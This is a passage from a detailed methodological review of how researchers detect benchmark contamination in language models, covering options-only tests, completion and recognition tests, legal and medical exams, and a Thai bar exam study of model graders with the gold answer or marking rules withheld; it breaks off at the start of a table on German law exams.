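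A more serious weakness is that OPD could score well by distinguishing HellaSwag items from MMLU items, and there is good reason to think it partly did. A model that Chandak and colleagues trained on options alone got 87% of new HellaSwag items right. Llama-2-7B may have learned the same stylistic cues from its 5,000 training items. If so, OPD would also have flagged many HellaSwag items that the model had never seen. Training on half of HellaSwag and using the other half as the clean set would have tested for this.

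The false alarm rates also come from a weak model that scored close to chance on MMLU's options alone before the experiment. A stronger model can get more clean items right by reasoning, and OPD would count those items as contaminated.

Cao and colleagues then removed flagged items from the benchmarks, using all 17 models and the rule of two right answers out of four. Scores fell on nearly every benchmark, by an average of 22.8 points on HellaSwag. Some of this fall comes from the selection method, which removes items that models find easy. The rule also removes many items when there are many models. A model that guesses at random gets at least two out of four right on 26% of items. If 17 such models guessed independently, and a flag from any one of them were enough to remove an item, fewer than 1% of the items would survive. Real models agree with each other much more than random guessers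 do, but so little of C-Eval was left that Cao and colleagues dropped it from this part of the study.

### Reasoning models and the missing question

In 2024, Balepur and colleagues proposed that models sometimes work out the missing question from the options. They asked each model to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this was about as accurate as answering from the options directly. They checked 43 cases in which Llama-2 70B had chosen the right option after writing a question that the options could answer. In 42% of these, its question meant the same as the original. The two methods succeeded on overlapping but clearly different sets of items, so they concluded that reconstructing the question explained only part of the models' success without it.

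It is easier to study how models choose an answer without the question when they write out their reasoning. In their 2025 follow-up, Balepur and colleagues tested 12 newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level benchmark SuperGPQA. All 12 models beat chance without the question, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

The researchers read 180 examples of the models' reasoning on ARC and sorted the strategies into five kinds: recalling facts about the options, eliminating false options, noticing patterns, guessing the question, and relying on shallow cues (such as choosing 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number). Shallow cues were more common when the model got the item wrong. When a model guessed the question and chose the right option, its guess at the question was usually correct (77% of cases on MMLU and slightly more on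 ARC).

A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues checked for this by, for example, duplicating the right answer or replacing it with nonsense, and the models always either mentioned the change or switched their answer. The researchers still treat the reasoning as "soft evidence".

In their experiments, reasoning before answering improved options-only accuracy in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with at least 25 when the model had the question. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer helped only slightly. These results count somewhat against the idea that models reconstruct the question step by step. If reconstruction took deliberate reasoning, more reasoning should have helped more. Models may infer easy questions without writing anything down, or much of their success may come from something else, such as memory.

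*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that checks benchmarks for faulty items. Three models answer each item from the options alone and guess the question. The toolkit reports a shortcut only if the models find the right answer and the guessed question doesn't match the real one. By this measure, 21% of the items in a benchmark about social situations had shortcuts.

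The rule is sensible for finding badly written items, but it can't detect contamination, because a model that has memorised an item can also give its question. BenchMarker therefore checks for contamination separately, by searching the web for the item. When this check reported a copy, human annotators agreed 86% of the time, but the check missed many copies that the annotators found. Models also tended to score higher on flagged items. Even so, a web search can't show whether a given model has memorised an item.

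### Items from law and medicine

Most of the benchmarks above contain school science, common sense or general academic questions. *ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) was an early test closer to the professions. It contains 6,138 logical reasoning questions, mostly from the admission tests for US law schools (the LSAT) and business schools (the GMAT). Yu, Jiang and colleagues trained models on the answer options alone and used them to divide the 1,000 test items into an easy set, which these models could solve, and a hard set. The best models of the time, given the full items, did well on the easy set and were close to guessing on the hard one. Some of that gap comes from the selection, since the hard items were ones that similar models had failed. But the hard items were not harder for people, as graduate students did about equally well on both sets.

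Ovcharov's study of the Ukrainian judicial exam is the largest options-only test on professional items covered here. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each of the 11,990 items eight times, with the options in a new random order each time, and 38.3% of its answers were correct. It got 1,419 items right on all eight attempts, where random guessing would be expected to produce fewer than one. Ovcharov then removed every item that Haiku had got right at least five times. This is almost the same procedure as OPD, but Ovcharov treats the removed items as guessable, whereas Cao and colleagues would call them contaminated.

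Without the questions, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 items, which is below chance, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. Ovcharov tested 18 models that had not been used to select the items, including GPT-5.6, and compared each one's score with the score expected from its preference for certain answer positions. GPT-5.6 was 26.5 points above that level, Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0 points, GPT-5.4 10.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.1 points. None of the other 14 was more than 3.1 points above it.

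The Ukrainian question bank has been public since 2024, so the models may have seen it in training. Ovcharov looked for direct signs that they could recall it and found none. Copying from statutes does not explain the scores either. A program that searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the wording of each option would have answered only 12.8% of the items correctly, mostly because it seldom found exactly one match. Ovcharov attributes the scores to capable models recognising which option sounds like real law. Familiarity with legal doctrine is a plausible cause, but reworded copies of the items in the training data could produce similar scores and leave little for a recall test to detect.

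The test's usefulness depends on the format of the options. Ovcharov ran the same test on LEXam, a benchmark built from 340 law exams, and models scored at chance. Its four-choice items list several statements in the question and offer options such as "i and iii", which mean nothing alone. This protects LEXam from guessing, but it also makes the options-only test useless for detecting contamination there, because even a model that had memorised every item in full could not tell which item a set of options belonged to.

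Medical exams also contain cues, though the evidence here does not come from showing language models the options alone. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) studied 839 four-option items from Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. A simple program that used features such as length, position and negation chose the right option 34.4% of the time. Always picking the longest option did just as well, at 34.6%, compared with 27.8% in the Ukrainian exam. The best language model scored 94.8% on the full items. After adjusting for how hard the items were for human candidates, the study found no clear sign that models did better on items the program could solve. These cues can raise an options-only score to about 10 points above chance, but they can't account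 for much of a score near 95%.

People can exploit such cues too. WGU Labs, a research group linked to an online university in the US, gave 12 technology students three-option items on nursing or primary school teaching. An AI system had generated the items, so the students are very unlikely to have seen them before. Half of the items had no question. Most of the students knew little about either subject, yet they got 67.1% of all the items right, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing, and removing the question made little difference. In one item, the wrong option "fixed mindset" suggested that its opposite, "growth mindset", was the answer. The study is tiny, and items written by AI may be easier to guess than those written by a licensing board.

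## Asking a model to complete or recognise an exam item

An options-only test measures whether a model finds the right answer, which it can often do by reasoning. Other tests ask the model for the exact wording of the missing part. Suppose an experimenter shows a model the boiler question as far as "Ms Okafor took delivery of a boiler on" and asks it to continue. Knowing the law of sale would not help it write "1 March. On 20 March it began to leak", because whoever wrote the question invented those details. A model that reproduces them has almost certainly seen the question.

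If an exam question quotes a real statute and the experimenter cuts the text partway through the quotation, a model may complete it by reciting the statute, even if it has never seen the exam. A completion test on a law exam should therefore score only the facts invented for the exam.

### Completing an item from its opening

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Time Travel in LLMs*. They gave a model the dataset's name, the part an item came from (training or test), the item's opening and its label, if it had one. They told the model to finish the item exactly as it appeared in the dataset. They used ten items from each part, and counted the part as contaminated if the model reproduced at least one item exactly or two almost exactly. They used GPT-4 to identify which completions matched, giving it a few human judgements as examples.

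The tests covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on both parts of seven datasets, none of them an exam. The automatic verdicts matched those of two human experts in all 14 cases for GPT-4 and 13 of 14 for GPT-3.5. But the experts applied the same rule to the model's completions, so their agreement shows that GPT-4 can recognise a matching text, not that the rule detects contamination. Better evidence comes from a second experiment, in which Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets and it then reproduced at least one item from each exactly.

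Naming the dataset can help a model recall an item, but it also tells the model what format to use. One example comes from WNLI, a set of puzzles about pronouns. The first sentence describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree and ends "It waited at the top." When the prompt named WNLI, GPT-4 correctly gave the second sentence as "The cat waited at the top", but it wrote something looser when the prompt did not. A model that had only read a description of WNLI might know that the second sentence replaces the pronoun with a noun, and could have produced the same answer. Reproducing a long, arbitrary passage is much better evidence of memorisation than reproducing a short, predictable one.

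*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports a similar test on questions from the US medical licensing exam (USMLE). The researchers cut each question in half, gave GPT-4 the first half and had it generate text as long as the second. They counted the output as a near-exact match if fewer than 5% of the characters differed from the original. They used two official sources, a sample exam and 2,173 self-assessment questions bought from the National Board of Medical Examiners.

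GPT-4 did not reach 50% overlap on any question from either source. On SQuAD 2.0, a public set of reading questions, it reached 99% overlap for 17% of the items. The researchers say the method has "high precision but unknown recall", and the SQuAD result suggests that recall is low. If GPT-4's training data contained all of that dataset, the test missed about 83% of it.

The researchers concluded that the official medical questions were probably not in GPT-4's training data, partly because they were behind a paywall. The paywall argument is reasonable for the self-assessments, but the sample exam came from files on the USMLE's own website. The researchers also asked GPT-4 only for the text of the questions, so the test could not show whether the model had memorised any answers.

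### Supplying the answer options

An experimenter can also give a model the whole question and see whether it supplies the options. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *MMLU-CF* with 40 models and 1,000 sampled cases. The prompt told the model to answer A, B, C or D but left out the options, and some models filled them in. About 10% of the models exactly reproduced between 1% and 5% of the MMLU options, and the rest reproduced less than 1%.

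Wrong options are a good target for this test because a person who knows the subject can work out the right answer but usually can't tell which wrong ones the examiner chose. In some subjects, though, the wrong options are fairly predictable. One question in the study is which disease doctors treat with recombinant alpha-iduronidase. A model listed Fabry disease, Gaucher disease, Hurler syndrome and Pompe disease, exactly as in MMLU. These are all inherited enzyme disorders of the same family, listed alphabetically, so a model with good medical knowledge would have some chance of producing the same list without having seen the question.

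Zhao and colleagues also ran the test on their own benchmark, MMLU-CF, and every model matched less than 0.2% of the options. They took this as confirmation that the benchmark is free of contamination. But they had built it by rewording questions from public websites, shuffling the options and sometimes replacing one. A model that had memorised the original web page might give the original options in the original order, which would count as a miss.

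A looser version of the test is much more sensitive. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* had each model write out the options and flagged an item if the model reproduced even one of them. The researchers checked this method on 600 items, using models they had trained on 300 of them. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100, was between 82 and 88 for MMLU and at least 96 for HellaSwag. The method also flagged 26% of MMLU for GPT-4o and 39% for Qwen2.5-7B, both public models.

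Some of those flags are false alarms. The researchers found many in MMLU's moral scenarios questions, which all use the same few options, such as "Wrong, Not wrong". A law exam that repeatedly offers "Yes" and "No", or combinations such as "i and iii", would cause the same problem.

The study also tested a method that keeps the options but cuts the question down to its last seven words, and flags an item if the model still answers correctly. Its F1 score ranged from 51 to 71. Since half the items were leaked, flagging every item would have scored 67. The experiment also favoured this method, because the researchers used only items that the model had got wrong before training. On an ordinary exam, the method, like OPD, would wrongly flag clean items that a strong model can answer by reasoning.

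### Picking the original from altered copies

A model may recognise a text that it can't recite. It may also refuse to recite one, because some developers try to stop their models from reproducing copyrighted material. Golchin and Surdeanu's *Data Contamination Quiz* (2025) avoids both problems by using multiple-choice questions. For each item, GPT-4 writes four copies that replace some words with synonyms but keep the meaning and sentence structure. The model under test has to give the letter of the original.

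To correct for models' preference for certain letters, the quiz has two rounds:

1. In the first round, options A to D are the four altered copies and E is "none of these". The original does not appear. Any letter from A to D that the model picks less than 20% of the time is "non-preferred".
2. In the second round, the original replaces the copy at a non-preferred letter. The model repeats this round for each non-preferred letter, and its best score is the maximum estimate of contamination.

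Putting the original at a letter the model rarely picks prevents a bias towards, say, A from being mistaken for memorisation. Testing several letters matters because the same bias can also hide memorisation. In one news dataset, GPT-4 picked the original for 88% of the items when it was option B, but only 75% when it was option D.

The minimum estimate corrects the best score for chance, using a formula called Cohen's kappa:

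κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items for which the model picked the original, and *p*ₑ is the share for which it picked the same letter in the first round, when the original was absent. On a set of film reviews, GPT-3.5's best score was 55%, when the original was placed at a letter the model had picked 16% of the time in the first round. Kappa is (0.55 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16) = 0.46, so the quiz's estimate of contamination is between 46% and 55%.

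To check the quiz, Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets and quizzed them on 100 of those items. The estimates ranged from 66% to 87%, although the models had trained on all the quizzed items. Their older completion method gave estimates of at most 1%. When they used 100 items from outside the training sample, no estimate was higher than 5%.

The quiz looks less precise when the sample mixes contaminated and clean items. In one test, 50 of the 100 items were contaminated, and GPT-3.5 picked the original version of 48. Only 35 of those 48 were contaminated. The other 13 were items it had not been trained on, which is a false alarm rate of 26% among the clean items. In the three other mixed tests, this rate was between 10% and 20%. The overall estimate was accurate because the 15 misses and 13 false alarms nearly cancelled out, but a hit on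 a particular item was much less reliable.

Samuel and colleagues suggest that false alarms may occur because swapping in synonyms often makes a text less natural, so a model may pick the original because it reads better. The low scores on untrained items count against this explanation for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, at least on those two datasets. But newer models may be better at detecting awkward wording. Legal questions could make the task easier still, because many legal terms have no exact synonym, and a model can easily reject a copy that replaces "consideration" with "thoughtfulness".

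### The quiz on tax law

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators*, gave a version of the quiz to 13 models or model settings. They used SARA, a set of short problems on US tax law. In 276 of these, the model must decide whether a statement follows from the facts and the statutes, and in the other 100 it must calculate the tax owed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the altered copies.

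The table gives the quiz results alongside the models' scores on SARA when they had the statutes and answered directly. A dash means the study gives no overall figure.

| Model | Quiz estimate of contamination | Correct on statements | Correct on calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.5–92% | 95% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8–82% | 90% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 67.1–73% | 90% | 73% |
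| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 63.7–67% | – | – |
| o3 | 62.4–68% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60.2–63% | – | 49% |
| o4-mini | 56.6–64% | 94% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7–61% | 93% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9–57% | 94% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.9–44% | 89% | 55% |
| o3-mini | 34.4–41% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8–37% | 86% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 24.5–29% | 83% | 10% |

SARA has been public since 2020, so at least one of these models has probably seen it. The exact percentages are less certain, because stronger models may be better at spotting the altered copies. The estimate for GPT-5.2 also changed by a few points with the amount of reasoning, although the model and its training data were presumably the same. The quiz had no control set of newly written tax problems.

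Models with higher quiz estimates tended to score higher on SARA. Across the nine models with both scores, the correlation between the lower estimate and accuracy is about 0.70 for statements and 0.76 for calculations. But newer models tend to have both more recent training data and greater ability, so quiz estimates and accuracy would rise together even if exposure didn't affect accuracy. GPT-5.1 is an exception, since it had a lower quiz estimate than GPT-5.2 but did better on both tasks.

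Kordjamshidi and colleagues also had the models translate the facts of each problem into a formal language, and left the legal reasoning to a program with hand-coded tax rules. Accuracy was then only weakly related to the quiz results. On statements, for example, Gemini 3 Pro scored 87% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84%. Memory may have been raising the direct scores, or the program may have taken over the part of the task where the models differed most in ability.

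The researchers conclude that contamination "substantially inflated" the reported scores, but they acknowledge in their discussion of the quiz that these correlations do not establish a cause. The second statement is better supported. They also tested the models on SARA with altered rules and figures, which is a more direct test of whether memory helped.

### Continuing the essays that a judge grades

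Researchers can also use completion tests on models that grade. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, studied 12 models as judges of student essays and checked 11 for memorisation, because the provider withdrew the twelfth before the check. The essays came from two public collections, one of Brazilian practice essays for the national school-leaving exam and one of American school essays that has been online since 2012.

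Each judge received the first 150 words of up to 50 essays from each collection and had to continue them. Sunkavalli measured how much of the real continuation appeared, in the same order, in the judge's version. Some overlap is inevitable between texts on the same topic, so the judges also continued synthetic essays generated after their training had ended. Sunkavalli decided in advance to flag a judge on a collection if its overlap was more than three standard deviations above the overlap for the synthetic essays.

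None of the 22 combinations of judge and collection reached the threshold. This test is better designed than the medical one because its synthetic essays provide unseen text for comparison, which the medical test lacked. Sunkavalli still calls such tests "weak detectors" and says the result shows no detectable word-for-word memory but does not prove that the essays were missing from the training data.

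Another limitation of the test is that it checked whether a model remembered an essay's text, which would give a judge little advantage because the judge always receives the whole essay. Remembering the mark that a human examiner gave would help much more, and a model might have learned something about the marks without being able to continue the essay. The grading results offer some indirect evidence that the judges were not reproducing remembered marks. On the Brazilian essays, the judges' marks had a correlation of only 0.47 to 0.56 with the human marks, and 11 of the 12 judges were harsher than the humans on average. Judges that were reproducing remembered marks would probably have come closer.

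### Detectors that disagree

Samuel and colleagues found that five detection methods gave mostly conflicting results. The methods included the completion test, the quiz and two based on the probability a model assigns to a text. Across all the results, the strongest correlation between any two methods was 0.32, and the others were all between −0.2 and 0.2. The correlation between the completion test and the quiz was −0.07.

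The two tests can give very different results for the same model, as they did for GPT-4. In the quiz, which in this version had four options, GPT-4 picked the original 57% to 83% of the time, depending on the dataset. In the completion test, it produced one exact match and one near match from 130 items. The quiz suggests that GPT-4 had seen much of every benchmark, but the completion test suggests that it had seen almost nothing from any of them.

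Even the same test can give different results on the same model. Samuel and colleagues ran the completion test on the version of GPT-4 that Golchin and Surdeanu had used in 2023. They found no matches in two datasets that the earlier study had flagged, one of news articles and one of film reviews. Chance is a likely reason, because both studies used only ten items at a time. In their later work, Golchin and Surdeanu found that GPT-4 could reproduce about 3% of the news dataset's test items. At that rate, a random sample of ten would contain no such item about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰).

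The quiz also did badly on the Llama-2 70B model that Samuel and colleagues had deliberately contaminated. After they trained it on all the MMLU questions they were testing, its quiz score rose only from 29% to 33%, which is within the range of chance for 100 items. On the training part of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the score fell from 60% to 37% after they trained the model on a quarter of the dataset. Golchin and Surdeanu had much better results with a Llama 2 model of the same size. Samuel and colleagues used worked solutions in place of the original answers, which may explain the difference. The quiz may therefore work for one kind of training but miss another, and training on an exam book with worked solutions is closer to the kind it missed.

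### From a hit to an inflated score

Suppose an evaluator starts with a probability of 0.3, as in the earlier example of Bayes' rule, that a particular exam question was in a model's training data. The completion test finds 1% of contaminated items, its best result in the experiment with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and we assume it wrongly flags one clean item in 10,000. A hit then raises the probability of exposure to about 0.98, while a miss leaves it at about 0.30.

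In the worst of the mixed tests, the quiz found 70% of the contaminated items and wrongly flagged 26% of the clean ones. At those rates, a hit raises the probability that an item is contaminated only to 0.54, and a miss lowers it to 0.15. The quiz is more useful for estimating contamination across a whole exam, while a long word-for-word completion is much stronger evidence about a single question.

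Neither method shows that exposure raised the model's score. A model may have seen a question without its answer, or may have been able to answer it anyway. According to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, OpenAI found that GPT-4 did no better on contaminated items than on clean ones in the benchmarks it checked.

The leakage study that had models write out the options gives a more detailed comparison. GPT-4o answered 87% of its flagged MMLU items correctly, compared with 85% of the whole benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 96%, compared with 85%. But three smaller models did worse on the items they had apparently memorised:

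| Model | Correct on flagged items | Correct on all of MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 39% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64% | 70% |

False alarms may explain part of this difference, if the questions with stock answer options are also harder than average. The difference could also be real, because a model can learn to continue a text without learning which option is right.

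Removing flagged items and recalculating the score does not establish whether memorisation raised it either. The researchers removed every item that at least one model had apparently memorised and answered correctly, which was 46.6% of MMLU, and scores fell by between 2 and 5 points. But removing items because a model answered them correctly tends to lower scores by itself. When the researchers removed all the flagged items, including those the models had got wrong, some models' scores went up.

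## Withholding the gold answer or the marking rules from a model that grades

In their study of the Thai bar exam, Akarajaradwong and colleagues withheld the gold answer from three model judges in one run and the marking rules in another. In both runs, agreement among the judges was lower than when they had all the inputs, but higher than agreement among three human examiners who had all the inputs. The researchers concluded that the gold answer explains only part of the judges' agreement. Memory could explain some of the rest, but so could knowledge of the law or a shared bias.

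### The exam and the marking rules

The Thai bar exam consists of essay questions, each marked out of 10, and candidates must pass it before they can become judges. For a mock exam in early 2026, three examiners (A, B and C) trained by the Thai Bar Council wrote three questions on partnership and company law, along with the gold answers, before anyone sat the exam.

The candidates were eight language models and 42 law students and legal practitioners. The human candidates wrote by hand under supervision, and the researchers put the models' answers into the same booklets. The examiners did not know that any of the candidates were models. Each examiner marked all 50 answers to one question. The researchers then chose five candidates, including Claude 4.6 Opus, and had the other two examiners mark those candidates' answers as well, so 15 answers had marks from all three examiners.

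A panel of 26 models marked the same 15 answers. The human markers had the same inputs as the models, including the gold answer and the Bar Council's marking regulation. No marker saw another's marks. The ablations used three of the models (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro), which the researchers picked before collecting any scores.

The regulation has eight tiers, which combine the candidate's conclusion with the quality of the reasoning:

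| Conclusion | Unusable reasoning | Somewhat acceptable | Acceptable | Good | Very good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the gold answer | 0–1 | 2–5 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–10 |
| Differs from it | 0 | 1–2 | – | 2–4 | – |

A right conclusion with unusable reasoning therefore earns fewer marks than a wrong one with good reasoning. The regulation doesn't define "acceptable" or "good", so examiners rely on their training and experience.

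The gold answer tells a judge which row of the table applies, and the regulation tells it how many marks each tier is worth.

### Krippendorff's alpha

The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares two averages:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ, the observed disagreement, is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same answer. *D*ₑ, the expected disagreement, is the average squared difference between any two scores in the whole set, regardless of rater or answer. If the raters always agree, *D*ₒ is 0 and alpha is 1. If scores for the same answer differ as much as scores picked at random, alpha is 0. If they differ more than that, alpha is negative.

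For the three examiners' 45 scores, *D*ₒ is 5.97 and *D*ₑ is 9.31, so alpha is 1 − 5.97/9.31 = 0.36. For the three model judges with full inputs, *D*ₒ is 1.17 and *D*ₑ is 4.98, so alpha is 0.77.

Alpha does not depend on whether the scores are right. If all three judges added a mark to every score, the differences between scores would stay the same, and so would alpha. Alpha does depend on how much the scores vary overall. Judges who gave every answer a 7 or an 8 could have a very low alpha even though they never differed by more than one mark.

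### An answer that divided the examiners

Most of the examiners' disagreement came from Question 2, in which a company replaced its directors on 26 February 2012 and registered the change two days later. On 1 March, before the official gazette had published the change, two of the former directors bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. Under the gold answer, the seller can demand the price from the company because Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code protects a good-faith seller from the argument that the directors had no authority. A separate part of the question asked about a purchase by the new directors.

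One candidate reached the right conclusion on both parts but never cited Section 1023/1. The candidate argued that outsiders could not have known about the change before the gazette published it, and that buying refrigerators fell within the company's purpose under Section 66.

Examiner A gave this answer 1 mark, treating the missing section as decisive. Examiner B gave it 7 and commented that the section was implicit, and examiner C gave it 8. The three model judges all noticed the missing section, gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5, and placed the reasoning in the "acceptable" tier. The regulation has no rule for a right conclusion that lacks a decisive citation, so the same omission can put an answer in the 0–1 tier or the 7–8 tier.

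In the published English translation, the candidate cites only Section 66, but examiner A and all three model judges credited the answer with using Section 1023, and two of the judges added Section 1022. They may have recognised those rules in the candidate's discussion of registration and publication. Or the gold answer, which cites both sections, may have led them to credit citations the candidate did not make. Comparing the judges' written reasons with and without the gold answer would help to show which explanation is right.

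The examiners split the same way on two more answers to Question 2. These three answers account for 72% of the observed disagreement among the examiners. Without them, alpha is 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the judges. On Questions 1 and 3 combined, it is 0.75 for both groups.

Of the 26 models, 22 gave the three disputed answers an average of at least 5, close to the marks from B and C. Three models averaged between 4.5 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near A's marks, averaging 2.33, though it gave one of the answers 5.5. Models of different sizes from different developers leaned the same way on a point that neither the regulation nor the gold answer settled. B and C may have the better reading, but the models' agreement is weak evidence of that if they all share the same leaning.

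### The judges with an input missing

The ablations gave these results:

| Raters and inputs | Alpha | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three model judges, all inputs | 0.77 | 0.54 to 0.91 |
| Three model judges, no regulation | 0.57 | Not reported |
| Three model judges, no gold answer | 0.47 | Not reported |
| Three examiners, all inputs | 0.36 | −0.09 to 0.71 |

The falls are probably not just random variation between runs. When the judges marked the 15 answers three more times with full inputs, alpha stayed between 0.76 and 0.82.

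It is less clear whether the falls would occur with other answers, because 15 is a small sample. The interval for the full inputs includes 0.57, and its lower end is not far above 0.47. Comparing the intervals would be too cautious a test, since the judges marked the same answers each time. It would be better to resample the answers and recalculate the difference. Akarajaradwong and colleagues did this for the gap between judges and examiners with full inputs (interval 0.03 to 0.76), but not for the ablations.

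The researchers also report conflicting figures for alpha when judges have the full regulation but no gold answer. They write that it is about 0.5 to 0.6, which they describe as lying between the two ablations, but the run with those same inputs produced 0.47. The 0.47 figure is safer to use because it appears in their results table and again in their discussion.

Part of the fall in alpha without the regulation may come from one judge, GPT-5.4 Pro, whose average score rose by 0.87 in that run. Adding 0.87 to each of its scores would alone have lowered alpha from 0.77 to about 0.66, roughly half of the actual fall. The judges may still have mostly agreed about which answers were better, but disagreed about how many marks to give them.

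The researchers stress that alpha stayed above the examiners' 0.36 in both ablations, but that figure is low because of examiner A's marks on three answers. Examiners B and C reached 0.76 as a pair, far above the judges without the gold answer. The gap between 0.47 and 0.36 is also small compared with the width of the examiners' interval. The examiners always had the gold answer, so the study can't show how well experienced lawyers agree without it.

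### Reasons for the remaining agreement

Akarajaradwong and colleagues accept that the models may have learned general patterns of Thai law from public sources. They infer from the 0.47 that the gold answer "contributes to but does not fully explain" the judges' alignment with the majority of examiners.

The evidence supports the first half of this claim better than the second. Taking away the gold answer moved one score by as much as 3.5 marks, so at least one judge was using it. But alpha among the judges measures their agreement with each other, not their alignment with the examiners. Without the gold answer, the judges could still have agreed if they had all moved towards examiner A's strict reading, or towards a reading that no examiner held. To test alignment, the researchers would need to compare the judges' scores with those of examiners B and C in each run. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*,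 a survey of research on grading legal answers, likewise objects that the judges' close agreement with each other in the full-input run doesn't show that they agree with the examiners.

On one answer to Question 1, the three judges agreed with each other but were probably wrong. They had the gold answer and decided that the candidate's conclusion matched it, while Examiners B and C decided that it did not. The scores still look similar (4, 4 and 5.5 from the judges, 4 and 3 from the examiners) because the tiers for right and wrong conclusions overlap. The judges' agreement raises alpha here whether or not they were right.

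Different models often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined the errors of an automatic grader on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Three language models gave the same wrong verdict in 55.8% of cases, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

 The judges in the Thai study could likewise agree without the gold answer because they misunderstood the law in the same way.

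Leniency is another possible shared bias. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges that had no reference answer (the general term for a gold answer). Their ratings bunched near the top of the scale and varied between runs. Both effects would tend to lower alpha, so they might explain some of the fall to 0.47. But a general leniency shared by all the judges would not show up in alpha.

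Claude 4.6 Opus had also written three of the 15 answers it graded. The gold answer may limit any bias this causes. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), judges with a reference answer showed no significant tendency to favour their own output. Without the gold answer, Claude would have to decide what the law required, and would probably reach the same view as it had in the exam.

Memory of the gold answers is the least likely explanation, since the examiners had only just written them. The fall in alpha when the researchers withheld the gold answer also counts against it. A judge that had memorised the answer would lose little, because it would still have the full question to prompt its recall. The agreement that remains is weak evidence of memory, as it is for judges in general.

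### The exam as a test without the gold answer

The models that sat the exam had only the question, so their results are also evidence about whether they had memorised the gold answers:

| Candidate | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 6 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
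| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| GLM-5 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Minimax M2.5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Average of the 42 humans | 3.86 | 4.45 | 3.73 | 12.04 |

Akarajaradwong and colleagues write that two models reached the usual pass mark of 15, but their table shows that three did. Fifteen of the 42 humans passed.

Question 1 is about three partners who sell grilled chicken. One orders 100,000 baht's worth of chicken over the objections of the other two, who refuse the delivery. The supplier can claim the money from all three, because Section 1050 makes every partner liable to outsiders for ordinary business. Section 1033, which bars a partner from making a contract over another's objection, applies only between partners. Models that missed this distinction lost most of their marks.

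Five of the eight models scored 2 or less on this question. A model that had memorised the gold answer could have written it out, so these scores are good evidence that those five had not memorised it, or at least could not recall it from the question. Examiner A, who marked Question 1, was the strictest of the three, and another examiner might have given higher marks. But even a strict examiner would have given high marks to an answer that reproduced the gold answer.

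The high scores are harder to interpret, because Gemini's 9 on Question 1 and the three 7s on Question 2 could come from knowing the Civil and Commercial Code.

These results could be used to test whether legal knowledge explains why the judges agreed without the gold answer. As candidates, the three judges scored 6, 9 and 2 on Question 1, so they had very different ideas of the right answer. Their scores were much closer on Question 2 (7, 6 and 7) and Question 3 (7, 5 and 7). If they marked from their own view of the law, they should have disagreed most on Question 1. The study reports the ablation results only for all 15 answers together, so it doesn't show whether they did.

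A model that has the gold answer does not need to be able to answer the question itself in order to grade it. Grok 4.1 Fast had the lowest exam total, but when it judged with full inputs, its marks correlated at 0.75 with examiner C's and 0.48 with examiner B's. *Reference-Guided Verdict* found that models could accurately judge other answers to questions they had answered wrongly, once they had the reference. Without a reference, judges agree with experts only on questions they can answer themselves, according to the research that Nagl surveys. Withholding the gold answer therefore makes a grading test partly a test of legal knowledge.

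### German law exams

Comparing judges with human graders gives more direct evidence of each input's value than comparing judges with each other. In *GradeLegal*, Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had 27 models mark German student essays with a rubric (a list of what earns marks), with a sample solution, with both and with neither. The essays were 71 take-home answers to a criminal law case and 16 answers from a mock exam in public law.

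The researchers measured agreement with the human marks by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large differences more heavily than small ones. These are some of the results for public law:

| Judge | Neither | Rubric only | Solution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
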